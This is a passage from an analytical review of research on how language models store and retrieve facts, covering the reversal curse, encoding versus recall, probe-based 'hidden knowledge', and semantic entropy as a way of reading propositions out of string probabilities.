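The bridge worked only partly in a real language model. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on 100 randomly paired couples. With the bridge, it answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, compared with zero without it. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, so they had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times. The new sentence is more informative because it shows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", though it never mentions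 Bob. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names, falling from nearly 100% for names of one token to 10% for names of three. A common error was to answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

### Looking inside models that answer both questions

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models in which masked training, or left-to-right training with a masked copy, had removed the reversal failure. They wanted to see whether the two directions of a fact had merged. They trained the models on facts of the form "A > B", where A is the source, B is the target and ">" stands for a relation. Most facts appeared in both directions so that the models could learn that the relation was reversible, but the test facts appeared only in the forward direction.

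They trained a small network from scratch on a dataset of arbitrary symbols. For the other datasets they used existing models, BERT-large for masked training and Google's Gemma-3 4B for left-to-right training with a masked copy. One of those datasets consisted of comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another of Berglund's invented celebrities. The table shows the percentage of reverse questions each model answered correctly.

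| Dataset | Masked training | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Source name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary left-to-right training scored near zero. The gap between the first two columns may be due more to the large differences between BERT and Gemma than to the two methods.

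The last column comes from training that sometimes hid the relation or the target but never the source. The network could have both names in its input at once and use either to fill a gap, but it never had to produce the source name, and it failed every reverse question. In a related test, training hid the source and the relation but never the target. That model couldn't answer even the direct question, though the target had been in its input at every step, so a network evidently doesn't learn to produce a name just by reading it.

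The models that succeeded had learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". So they kept track of the relation, as a model that had stored a proposition would.

To look for a shared representation, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activations in each layer at the position where the answer belongs, once for the forward question and once for the reverse. They measured how far apart the two sets of activations were by cosine distance:

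distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The average distance between a fact and its reverse remained large across 20 facts. In the masked model, it was about the same as the distance between two unrelated facts.

Two states could be far apart and still be related in a regular way. In some older word representations, the step from "man" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "queen". If a model had a general way of reversing facts, the step from each fact to its reverse might follow a recognisable pattern too. So the researchers subtracted the activations for each reverse fact from those for the forward fact, and trained a probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts, with chance accuracy at 50%.

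The probe couldn't distinguish a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact in the left-to-right model trained with a masked copy, or from a jump to another fact about the same source in the masked model. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both methods store the two directions as separate entries. They are not entirely consistent about which method groups facts by their source, since the distance results favour one and the discussion of the probe favours the other.

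I put moderate weight on this conclusion. The distance analysis covers only 20 facts, and it compares activations at a point where one question needs the answer B and the other needs A. These activations would have to differ even if the model used a single stored fact to answer both questions. The comparison with unrelated facts partly reduces this concern, because activations that draw on a shared fact should still be closer together than activations for two facts picked at random. But the probe detects only linear patterns, and the researchers acknowledge that a more complicated rule could connect the two directions.

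The results about what a model has to predict are much firmer, since they rest on plain accuracy scores. They show that these fixes depend on training the model to produce the source, but not how the model stores what it learns.

### One matrix for both directions

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, found a different kind of pattern in models trained on family trees. They generated 1,000 families of ten people and trained left-to-right models with 206 million weights from scratch. For half the families, the text gave all 36 facts about who was whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which the models had to infer.

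They trained 27 models, three at each of nine levels of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at every step. All 27 learned the training text perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, every model failed on the missing facts. Above that level, some models still failed and others reached nearly perfect accuracy, even when only their random seeds differed. The failing model they studied closely scored below 40%. Each family has three fathers and three mothers, so guessing among the fathers or among the mothers would score about 33%.

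The researchers then tested three ideas about how the models might represent a relation. It could be a fixed step from one person's activations to the other's, a linear map from one to the other, or a bilinear relation. A bilinear relation assigns a matrix M to each relation and gives every pair of people a score:

score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

Here s and o are the lists of activations for the two people, and the raised T turns a column into a row. Suppose that Ann is married to Bob and Cora to Dan, and that a model represents them with two numbers each:

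Ann = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), Cora = (−1, 0), Dan = (0, −1)

If the matrix for "husband" has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the score is the first person's first number times the second person's second number. Ann and Bob score 1 × 1 = 1, while Ann and Dan score 1 × −1 = −1. Cora and Dan score −1 × −1 = 1, so one matrix picks out the right husband for both women.

Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix gives the matrix for "wife", with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Bob then scores 1 with Ann and −1 with Cora. The model doesn't have to store the wives separately, because the numbers that make Bob the best match for Ann also make Ann the best match for Bob.

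In the successful model, the accuracy of a probe of this form peaked at more than 95% in the middle layers, on families it had not been fitted to. A probe that recognised the family and the relation but ignored the person would score 33%. The linear and fixed-step probes scored around or below that level, and all three probes did poorly on the model that failed. Kim and colleagues also swapped the rows and columns of the matrices and multiplied pairs of them together. The swapped matrix for "husband" worked as one for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one for "father".

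In Kim's successful models, fixed steps worked only for husbands and wives, so a search for one characteristic step between related items would have missed most of the structure. This matters for the evidence from Coda-Forno and colleagues, though the two experiments aren't directly comparable because they looked at different activations.

A probe can find a pattern that the model doesn't use, so Kim and colleagues also ran a causal test. They changed weights in a single layer until a model named a different member of the family as a woman's husband, then checked whether it also named her as his wife and him as her children's father. They made 50 such edits to each model, and almost all of them changed the edited fact. The change generally spread to the related facts in models that had overcome the reversal curse, but hardly spread at all in the others. Across models, the accuracy of the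 bilinear probe accounted for about 94% of the variation in how far edits spread. If the models fall into two groups, as the training results suggest, much of that figure may reflect the difference between the groups.

The edited families came from the half whose text stated every relation, so all the models had read both "husband" and "wife" facts about them and could answer both questions before the edit. In some models the two answers changed together, and in others one changed without the other. I think this is the best evidence that a network of this kind can hold both directions in one structure, and that reading a fact in both directions doesn't guarantee that it will.

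The evidence comes from a very simplified setting, in which every fact had the same form, with no paraphrases, and family members shared a surname. A model asked for someone's father could copy the surname from the question and only had to choose a first name. Kim and colleagues don't claim that large commercial models have the same structure.

### When a name is a question and when it is an answer

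Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the failure to how models represent the people in a fact. The binding problem is a question in neuroscience about how the brain combines information from different places into one percept or piece of knowledge. Wang and Sun suggest that language models form a representation of Mary Stone when they read her name but fail to connect it with the one they use to produce her name as an answer.

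They first replaced each person's name with a single vector, and the network picked its answer by comparing its output with everyone's vectors. Standard left-to-right networks then learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the correct answer, was between 0.81 and 0.975. A model that always ranked the correct answer first would score 1, and one that always ranked it second would score 0.5. When each person instead had a name made of two tokens, accuracy fell to 0.0% regardless of the network's depth.

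Wang and Sun propose two causes. One is inconsistency: because the layers divide the work, as Grosse and colleagues also suggested, a name has one representation when the network reads it and another when the network is about to write it. The other cause is entanglement between people with similar names. Let a and b be the internal representations of two people, and let α and β be the activations that produce them. One training step changes a by

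−η|α|² gₐ − η(α · β) g_b

where η is the size of the step, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients, which say how the training error depends on a and b. The first term is the intended correction to a. The second is a correction meant for b, and it disappears only if the two names activate no units in common.

To test the first cause, they built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next person instead of the tokens of a name, and that uses the same recognition layers for people in its input and people it predicts. It could reverse facts without reversed text or masking, but it did worse as the network got deeper and as more people shared a first or last name. Adding layers that keep the representations of different names apart helped this model a great deal but did nothing for a standard model. Inconsistency therefore seems to be the more basic obstacle.

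Wang and Sun object that reversed text and masked training avoid the problem without solving it, because the model still doesn't store the two directions as one fact. They didn't test this, though Coda-Forno and colleagues later found some support for it. Their own solution has a similar weakness, because they gave the network the location of each person's representation, which a model trained on ordinary text would have to learn.

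### A forward edit that reverse questions don't reach

Diffusion language models are a useful test because they can predict the object of a sentence from its subject or the subject from its object. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited facts in two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, so that each model gave a new object for a subject. They then asked each model for the subject, given the new object. Before the edit, LLaDA-8B scored 22.35% on these reverse questions from its existing preferences alone. After the edit it scored 22.52%, although it gave the new answer to the original prompt 95.53% of the time. Dream-7B's reverse score went from 20.26% to 20.13%.

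The architecture lets the model predict a subject from an object, but the reverse question activates little of an edit made for the forward question. Guo and colleagues measured how much of an edit each question activates, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The figure for reverse questions was 0.08 after a forward edit and rose to 0.56 when they added a second edit for the reverse direction. With a wider set of masked versions of both edits, LLaDA-8B's reverse score reached 63.24%.

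They trace this to what the model uses to look up a fact. In the first layer, attention mixes the wording of the relation into the position of whichever name is visible, and the next eight layers use that mixture to look up the fact. The model therefore looks up something different when the subject is visible and the object hidden than when the object is visible and the subject hidden.

This need not conflict with Jeon and colleagues' finding that training LLaDA on one word order also raised the probability of the correct answer in the other, because their training and test questions both asked for the same name, given the same clue. One asked who has Bob as a child, and the other asked who Bob's parent is. Guo and colleagues changed the object the model gives for a subject, then asked for the subject given the object. So LLaDA appears to share a link across two word orders, but not between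 the subject-to-object and object-to-subject directions.

### What decides the outcome

The model has to learn to produce the source name, as it did with every method that removed the reversal failure. The identity bridge teaches this with a sentence that doesn't mention the other person, and in Kim's families every missing parent appears elsewhere as someone's husband or wife. But learning to produce the name isn't sufficient, because most of the people in Wang and Sun's test facts must have been the answer to some other question in training, and the standard models still scored zero.

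It also helps if a name has much the same representation when it appears in a question as when it is the answer. This would explain why one-token names worked so well for Ma and colleagues, and why Wang and Sun's models succeeded once each person was represented by a single vector. Kim's models are harder to explain this way because they read and wrote full names. Perhaps it was enough that they only had to choose a first name, or perhaps the dense network of family facts made the representations similar. Neither paper tests which of the differences between them matters.

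Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, seems to favour a shared structure. In Ma's experiments, reverse accuracy was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Kim's models never succeeded without a fair amount of weight decay. Family relations also suit a shared structure, because a few well-chosen numbers per person can replace dozens of separate links. Sharing saves much less when a fact stands alone, like the link between an invented director and her only film. If this is right, one model could hold some of its facts in a shared structure and others as separate entries.

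Separate entries for the two directions would favour the nominalist reading of the whole fact. "The model represents that Alice's husband is Bob" would then describe two links that training happened to create together, and a realist could defend a single state only within each direction. A shared structure like the one in Kim's models supports the realist reading across directions, though those experiments didn't vary the wording or the language.

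Even there, the structure looks more like a family tree than a list of propositions. One can read many propositions from a family tree, though none is written down separately. Similarly, the matrix for "husband" isn't specific to any couple, and the numbers for Ann and Bob help determine who their children's parents are as well as whom they married.

Whether a model keeps the two directions in separate memories can matter when a fact is edited. Kim's models answered the same questions about the edited families before someone changed a woman's husband. Afterwards, some of them named the new husband when asked about her, but did not name her when asked for his wife. Coda-Forno and colleagues call the question of separate memories "an implementation debate", given that the model answers correctly, which is reasonable for a model whose facts never change.

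## When a rewording fails, is the fact missing or out of reach?

A model can also fail on a fact when the question's wording changes but its direction does not. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar et al., 2021) addresses this problem. Fierro and colleagues cite it as evidence that models can give inconsistent answers to sentences with the same meaning, and they ask whether a model must get every paraphrase right to count as knowing the fact.

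When a model answers a question correctly but gets a reworded version wrong, it may lack the fact, and its first answer may have been a lucky guess or a memorised phrase. It may also have stored the fact but be unable to reach it from the new wording. Accuracy scores don't distinguish the two. A missing fact calls for more training text or a larger model, while a fact out of reach calls for better retrieval.

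### Encoding a fact and knowing it

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish missing facts from out-of-reach ones using only what models write. They compiled 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The Wikipedia text mentions the band before the bassist, so a direct question asks for the bassist and a reverse question asks for the band.

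Two of the ten questions test whether the model has the fact at all. One supplies the Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" and asks the model to continue it. The other supplies much the same text but ends by asking for the bassist's name. Four more questions omit the text. Two ask for the bassist and two for the band, with one of each pair worded much like Wikipedia and the other in conversational English. The last four repeat these questions with four answers to choose from.

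Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. If c answers to a question q are correct and i are incorrect, its grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

Let E be the two questions that include the Wikipedia text and Q the four open questions that don't. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

A model encodes the fact if ∃ q ∈ E such that g(q) > 0.5

A model knows the fact if ∀ q ∈ Q, g(q) > 0.5

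A model encodes a fact if text like its training text brings out the fact in at least one of two ways. It knows the fact if it usually gives the right answer to all four open questions. Neither definition uses the multiple-choice questions.

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models with and without thinking, which is text a model generates before answering. They didn't allow thinking in the tests of encoding, because a model might use it to work out an answer it hadn't stored. The table gives results for five models, as percentages of all the facts.

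| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

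GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, since overtaken by newer ones, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they still failed to recall 25 to 33% of them (another passage in the same paper gives 26 to 34%). In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they didn't encode.

Smaller models are missing many more facts. The smallest Gemma model failed to encode 85% of the facts and the largest 23%, but the largest also had far more facts that it encoded and couldn't recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but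 only 63.3% of the rare ones.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for the strongest models. But part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from their definitions, because a model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of two questions and knows it only if it passes all four of another set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.9 probability of passing each question of either kind, independently of the others. It will then encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, even though all the questions are equally hard.

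Answers to several questions about one fact are surely not independent, so the real effect must be smaller. But it would still widen the gap between encoding and knowing, and could also exaggerate the contrast between rare and popular facts. A fairer comparison would use a single question, asked once with the Wikipedia text before it and once without.

### What the encoding test measures

A defender of the string description can accept every figure in the table. To count as encoding a fact, a model only has to give the right words a high probability after a particular paragraph, which is a conditional distribution over strings. If the model had memorised the paragraph, we would expect the same words to become improbable after a bare question. Calling the fact "out of reach" assumes that the model stores a single fact that the bare question fails to retrieve, and the encoding test doesn't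 establish this. Petroni and colleagues made the same assumption when they called their scores a lower bound on what models know.

Researchers could test this by paraphrasing the Wikipedia paragraph and checking whether it still helps. If the model has memorised a string, much of the benefit should disappear. If the paragraph helps by bringing up the right subject, the paraphrase should work nearly as well.

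The results with thinking suggest that the fact is out of reach rather than missing. A model that thinks has only its own text to work from, not the Wikipedia paragraph, yet it often recalls a fact that it couldn't recall directly. It might sometimes reproduce the paragraph from memory, so the evidence isn't decisive.

### Two styles of wording

Calderon and colleagues compared questions that used Wikipedia's wording with questions in conversational English. They ran 104 statistical tests, one for each combination of the 13 models, thinking on or off, and four pairs of question types. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no significant differences.

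This is surprising, because many studies, which they cite, have found that models are sensitive to how a prompt is phrased. Their method may have removed some of that sensitivity, because they discarded any fact with an ambiguous question and took eight answers to each question instead of one.

The tests also compare a model's success rates on the two styles of wording, which can be equal even when the model gets different facts right in each. If a model answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly in each style, the tests would find no difference, even if it got only 400 of the facts right in both. So the result shows that neither style is harder on average, but not that a model which answers one wording correctly will also answer the other correctly, which is the consistency that the proposition description requires.

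Translation would be a stricter test than a change of style, since a question in Swahili may share no words with the English text except names. Calderon and colleagues varied only wording and direction. If they added translations to the set Q, a model would have to pass those questions too, so the share of facts it knows could only fall or stay the same. Their figures are therefore upper limits if knowing a fact includes being able to state it in every language one speaks.

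### Can a model choose an answer that it couldn't produce?

GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions, so the reversal curse also appears in models trained on ordinary text. The effect is much weaker than the near-total failure in Berglund's experiments, probably because the training text states many of these facts in both orders.

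This comparison could favour direct questions, because the encoding test, like a direct question, asks for the item that comes second in the text. Reverse questions were still harder when Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis on all the facts, encoded or not, and again separately for people, places and other types of answer.

With four options to choose from, the models no longer did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Nine did better, and the other four did about equally well. Luck can't explain this, since a model guessing at random would be right in more than half of eight attempts only about 3% of the time. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the association in only one direction should do badly on reverse questions in any format. They conclude that the models have learned the association both ways and fail only to recall it.

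A model that had stored only forward links could pass the same test by checking each option, as Lin's models seem to have done, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Asked which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, the model can take the option "Love and Money" and recall that the band's bassist was Paterson, without having stored any link from Paterson to the band.

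A model could also succeed by eliminating the wrong options. It could reject Friends Again because the question already names it as the musicians' former band. If it knows who played bass for Deacon Blue, it could reject that option too without knowing anything about Paterson.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the reverse question without options and measure the probability the model gives to the first token of each of the four band names. The model would not yet have read any of the names, so it would have no forward sentence to check. If it has a weak link from Paterson to Love and Money, that band's first token should be more probable than those of the three wrong options, even if a band outside the four is the most probable. If it has only the forward link, the right band should have no advantage over the other three.

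Some names are more common than others, so the researchers would have to measure how much each probability rises when the question mentions Paterson instead of an unrelated musician. They would also need facts that appear in only one order in the model's training data, because otherwise a reverse link could come from a sentence that mentioned Paterson first.

Together, the experiments on invented celebrities come close to this test. Berglund's models gave the right name no more probability than a random one when they read only the description. Lin's models could usually pick the name from four options, but only if the training text had put the name first. I think these results favour the forward check, at least for facts that a model has read in one order, but someone should run both tests on a single model before anyone relies on the comparison.

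For most facts in Calderon's benchmark, GPT-5 names the right subject without being shown any options. The disagreement is about the remaining quarter, where multiple-choice results are the main evidence for a link in the reverse direction.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how closely success in one direction is tied to success in the other. Without thinking, GPT-5 correctly answered both the direct and reverse questions for about 65% of the facts it encoded. The figures imply that it answered the reverse question correctly about 78% of the time when it got the direct question right, and about 55% of the time when it got the direct question wrong. Storing each fact once for use in both directions would produce some correlation, but so would differences in how well known the facts are, since a well-known fact is easier to recall in either direction.

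Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. Calderon and colleagues take this as further evidence that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. They note that the facts need no chain of reasoning, and that models trained to think became more consistent in their right answers, which random variation wouldn't explain. But a model that thinks can also make its own list of options by writing down several bands and checking the bassist of each, which requires only forward links.

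### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

If some facts inside a model never affect its output probabilities, the string description leaves something out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts. They measure knowledge by how well some score ranks the possible answers to a question:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

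Their definition averages K over all paraphrases of a question, but they used only one wording per question to save computing time. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations gives a clearly higher K than every score based only on its output probabilities.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model gave 1,000 answers to each question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was not among them. The internal score came from a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations after it had read the question and a candidate answer. The external scores were the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer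 true when asked.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives three of the scores from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
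| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing an answer ranks three pairs correctly, so K is 0.375. Its probability of calling an answer true ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

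The probe scored higher than every external measure for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than measuring how likely it was to write that answer, so asking in another format can reach a good deal of what a model can't produce.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under somewhat stricter conditions, the figure was 7.2%. Some of these successes may be luck, because a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first, especially when there are few candidates.

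The objection to multiple choice applies here too. The probe reads the model's activations after it has seen the candidate answer, so the probe could depend on a link from the answer back to the subject of the question. Some hidden facts might then be ordinary reversal failures. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test for this, but could by training models on invented facts in a known order.

### Is hidden knowledge already in the output?

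In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) reply that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it wrong. The model answered YES to all 1,200.

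A probe could still rank a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time. Ranking by the gap between the model's own probabilities for YES and NO worked 89% of the time. The model favoured YES so strongly that it gave YES a higher probability than NO for every conclusion, valid or invalid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did showing it four solved examples. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than the probability gap did.

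Changing the answer format caused other failures that had little to do with what the models had worked out. The 8-billion-weight model gave neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 free answers. When a 4-billion-weight model had to answer with a letter instead of a word, it ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones only 3% of the time under one ordering of the options, so it had evidently distinguished the conclusions but attached the wrong letters to them. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found a related mismatch. Probes trained to find the correct option were more accurate than the models' own choices, and other probes could predict those choices, often with more than 90% accuracy.

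The cut-off explanation doesn't apply to Gekhman's results. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a bias that raised every answer's score by the same amount wouldn't change it. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also did better than the model's probability of calling an answer true. That comparison is close to the one Villuri and colleagues ask for. Villuri's tasks were logic puzzles and paths through a grid, which test reasoning from a prompt more than memory for facts.

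They also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. A probe may therefore succeed by detecting what a bad answer looks like. This is less of a risk when the candidates are short names that answer the same question, but a control based on visible features would still be useful.

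A probe can also detect how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly from its activations on the question alone. Probes on a different model's activations mostly did just as well, because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. Where the models differed, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better on factual questions and no better on mathematics. The activations therefore contain only a little model-specific information about recall. Gekhman's measure avoids the problem of difficulty by ranking answers to the same question.

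A better challenge to Gekhman and colleagues' conclusion is that their definition requires the probe to beat every possible score based on the output, and they tried only three. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out facts that seem hidden. One could test this on the 9% of questions by supplying a passage that leads up to the answer, as in the encoding test. If the model then gave the answer, the fact would have been in its distribution over strings all along, conditional on a string nobody had tried.

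## Can propositions be recovered from a distribution over strings?

A fact missing from a model's answer to a plain question may still be in its distribution over strings. This suggests we might be able to settle the dispute by calculating, from the probability of every string, which propositions the model treats as true and how firmly. Describing the model in terms of propositions would then be a way of summarizing its distribution over strings.

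Recovering propositions from a distribution over strings would require grouping strings that mean the same thing and converting the probability that someone writes a sentence into the probability that the sentence is true.

### Probable sentences and true sentences

A model's probability for a sentence estimates how often the sentence appears in text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, distinguish this from the probability that the sentence is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat", so the second sentence must be at least as likely to be true as the first, but people may write it less often. Similarly, the probabilities that a sentence and its negation are true add up to one, but a model may give almost no probability to either string.

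Length lowers a string's probability even when every word is easy to predict. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each. The whole sequence has a probability of about one in 70,000.

A string's probability also depends on the speaker's style. Merrill and colleagues quote two lines from a translated Norse poem in the voice of the Viking hero Ragnar Lodbrok: "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." Lodbrok is more likely to produce these lines than someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit. A model's probability averages over all such speakers, so it depends on how much each speaker writes as well as on what they believe.

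A string's probability also depends on how common its wording is. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A.", a rarer name for the same country as "USA".

### Correct answers that compete with each other

In another of their examples, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so the model may choose "Puddle" instead. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, in which different strings for the same concept share a fixed amount of probability, so each gets less.

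*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by adding up the probability of every unlisted synonym of a listed option. It also gives a condition under which competition can't change the model's choice. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, and all unlisted strings together have 0.15, the second option would reach only 0.45 even if every unlisted string were a synonym of it. Competition therefore can't explain every wrong choice.

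Holtzman and colleagues correct for the competition by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt:

score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | neutral prompt)

For "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". GPT-3 gave "it was crowded" a higher probability than the better answer, "it was 3 AM", but the corrected score reversed the order. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" made the answer roughly fifty times less probable, although the meaning hardly changed. The difference disappeared when the researchers reversed the sentence and measured the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so" and after "It was 3:30AM so". The measured string was now the same in both cases, so different wordings were not competing for probability.

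The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions and from 61.0% to 66.7% on a set of common-sense questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on a set of easy school science questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the easy questions favour stock phrases, which the correction penalises.

The corrected score is useful for choosing from a list, but it isn't the probability of a concept. It doesn't add the probabilities of "Bathtub" and "Whirlpool bath". It also measures how much more probable an answer is than usual, so an improbable answer can outscore a probable one. With invented numbers, an answer that rises from 0.0000001 to 0.0001 scores 1,000, while one that rises from 0.001 to 0.3 scores 300.

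### Semantic entropy

A more direct method is to add up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used such sums to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer, as opposed to its wording. The measure is a form of entropy, which says how widely a distribution is spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

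The method samples several answers from the model and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. It then adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates the entropy of the totals.

Suppose a model that has to name the capital of France gives these four answers, with invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability p | −p ln p |
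|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| "Lyon" | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The last column adds up to 1.28 nats, the entropy over strings. The first three answers form one group with a probability of 0.9, which contributes 0.095, and "Lyon" still contributes 0.230. The entropy over meanings is therefore 0.33 nats. The remaining 0.95 nats come from uncertainty about how to say "Paris".

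An answer can have low semantic entropy and still be false. If the model gave 0.9 to wordings of "Lyon" and 0.1 to "Paris", the entropy would again be 0.33. Small samples can also make the estimate too low. Ten samples from the model in the table would include no "Lyon" answers about 35% of the time, and the estimate would then be zero. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) proposes generating answers that differ in meaning and reports better results on several question-answering tasks.

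The same paper argues that the original method lacked "proper theoretical grounding" and derives semantic entropy from the standard theory of uncertainty in classification. That theory separates aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread in one given model's predictions, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Semantic entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it shows how widely one set of weights spreads its answers, but not whether another set that fitted the training text equally well would have answered differently.

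### Does the grouping belong to the model?

Semantic entropy uses only the four probabilities from the model. The grouping comes from whoever or whatever judges which answers entail each other. We could just as easily group the answers by their first letter and calculate the entropy of those groups.

The judge also determines how fine the groups are. For a question about when something happened, a strict judge will separate "in 1965" from "in the mid-1960s" and a lenient one will merge them, which changes the entropy without changing the model's probabilities. The groups may therefore be no more than sets of strings that people find useful to group together, so a nominalist can accept the whole method.

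Having the model group its own answers by meaning would improve on this. If it reliably labels "Paris" and "It's Paris" as equivalent, the grouping at least matches its own behaviour. But those labels are also outputs, and a model could produce them without using any shared internal state when it answers the original question.

The pattern in the table still needs an explanation. Of all the strings a model could produce, a few that agree in meaning get nearly all the probability. An older model that had memorised three common sentences about Paris could show the same pattern, so the test would have to include wordings that are unlikely to be in the training text.

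### The bridging problem

Even a perfect grouping of strings by meaning gives only the probability that the model will express a given meaning, not its credence, which is its degree of confidence that a proposition is true. *Are language models rational?* treats getting from this probability to a credence as the main obstacle to asking whether a model's credences are coherent, and looks for a way to connect next-token probabilities to whole propositions. Keeling and Street examine several such connections and find that none works.

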